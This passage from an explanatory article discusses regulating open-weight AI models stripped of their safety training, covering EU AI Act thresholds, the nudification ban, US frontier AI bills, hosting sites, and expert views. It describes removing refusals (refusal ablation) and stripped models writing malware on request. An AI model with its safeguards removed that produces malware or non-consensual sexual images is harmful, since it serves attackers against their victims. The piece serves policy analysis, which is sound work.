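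Someone who modifies a model can become legally responsible as its "provider", but only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a rough test of whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second would do 6 × 10¹⁷ in ten minutes, about one 17-millionth of the threshold. Most people who strip safety training would therefore fall far below it. But the test is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that removing refusals changes a model's systemic risk.

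The guidelines also treat the person who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as its provider. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires hosting sites to provide a way to report illegal content and can make them liable if they knowingly leave it up. An uncensored text model is not generally illegal in itself, so the act gives sites little reason to remove one.

Sexual images are the main exception. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It will be harder to enforce against a general image model that someone has adapted at home than against an app that advertises and takes payments. For that reason, Bengio and colleagues want developers to remove models'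 ability to make such images in a way that survives later fine-tuning.

The United States has no federal law specifically about stripped models. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, according to a Transformer article, *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

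- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.

The approval requirement would matter most for open weights, because it would apply while the developer still controlled them. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would fit uncensored models less well, because a model stripped of its safety training that writes malware on request is doing what its user intended, even if the original developer never wanted that.

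Any one country can achieve only so much with such laws, because people can switch to models made elsewhere. Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight models, and an American approval rule wouldn't bind developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai. Congress would have more influence over the sites where people download the models. Hugging Face is based in New York, and Nvidia, another American company, agreed to buy it in 2026. But a law that forced American sites to drop Chinese models would also take them away from the many American start-ups that rely on them.

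### The case against restriction

Restricting open weights would make some safety research much harder. Researchers needed access to weights, which closed services don't give, to discover the refusal direction and to independently test tamper-resistant safeguards. Rules against publishing models stripped of their safety training would hinder researchers less, since a research group can usually make its own, but a ban on removing the training would stop this research altogether.

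Open weights also give people an alternative to a handful of large companies and can lower prices considerably. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cheap models help attackers, but they also help hospitals and small businesses that want to test their own networks and have much smaller budgets than governments. Companies that sell closed models would gain from restrictions on their open competitors, which is a reason to examine their evidence carefully, though not to dismiss it.

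The argument from user freedom is strongest when users put no one else at risk. Any rule broad enough to remove most uncensored models would mainly affect people who write fiction or dislike being refused, while the most dangerous users would have the strongest motive to find another copy. Restricting a single model or site is therefore fairly certain to burden lawful users, but its benefit depends on what everyone else publishes.

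Experts whom Transformer consulted disagreed about whether the benefits of freely available uncensored models outweigh the risks. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist, saw clear risks in giving the models away but accepted that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the benefits too small to justify the risks. Arditi, who helped introduce refusal ablation, wanted research into ways to let people customise a model without removing nearly all of its safeguards.

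These objections are strong against banning open weights or all abliterated models, but much weaker against removing a model that its maker advertises for attacking other people's computers, or one built to make sexual images of a real person without consent. Lawful users would lose very little if the main hosting sites removed such models, and Hugging Face's rules already forbid them.
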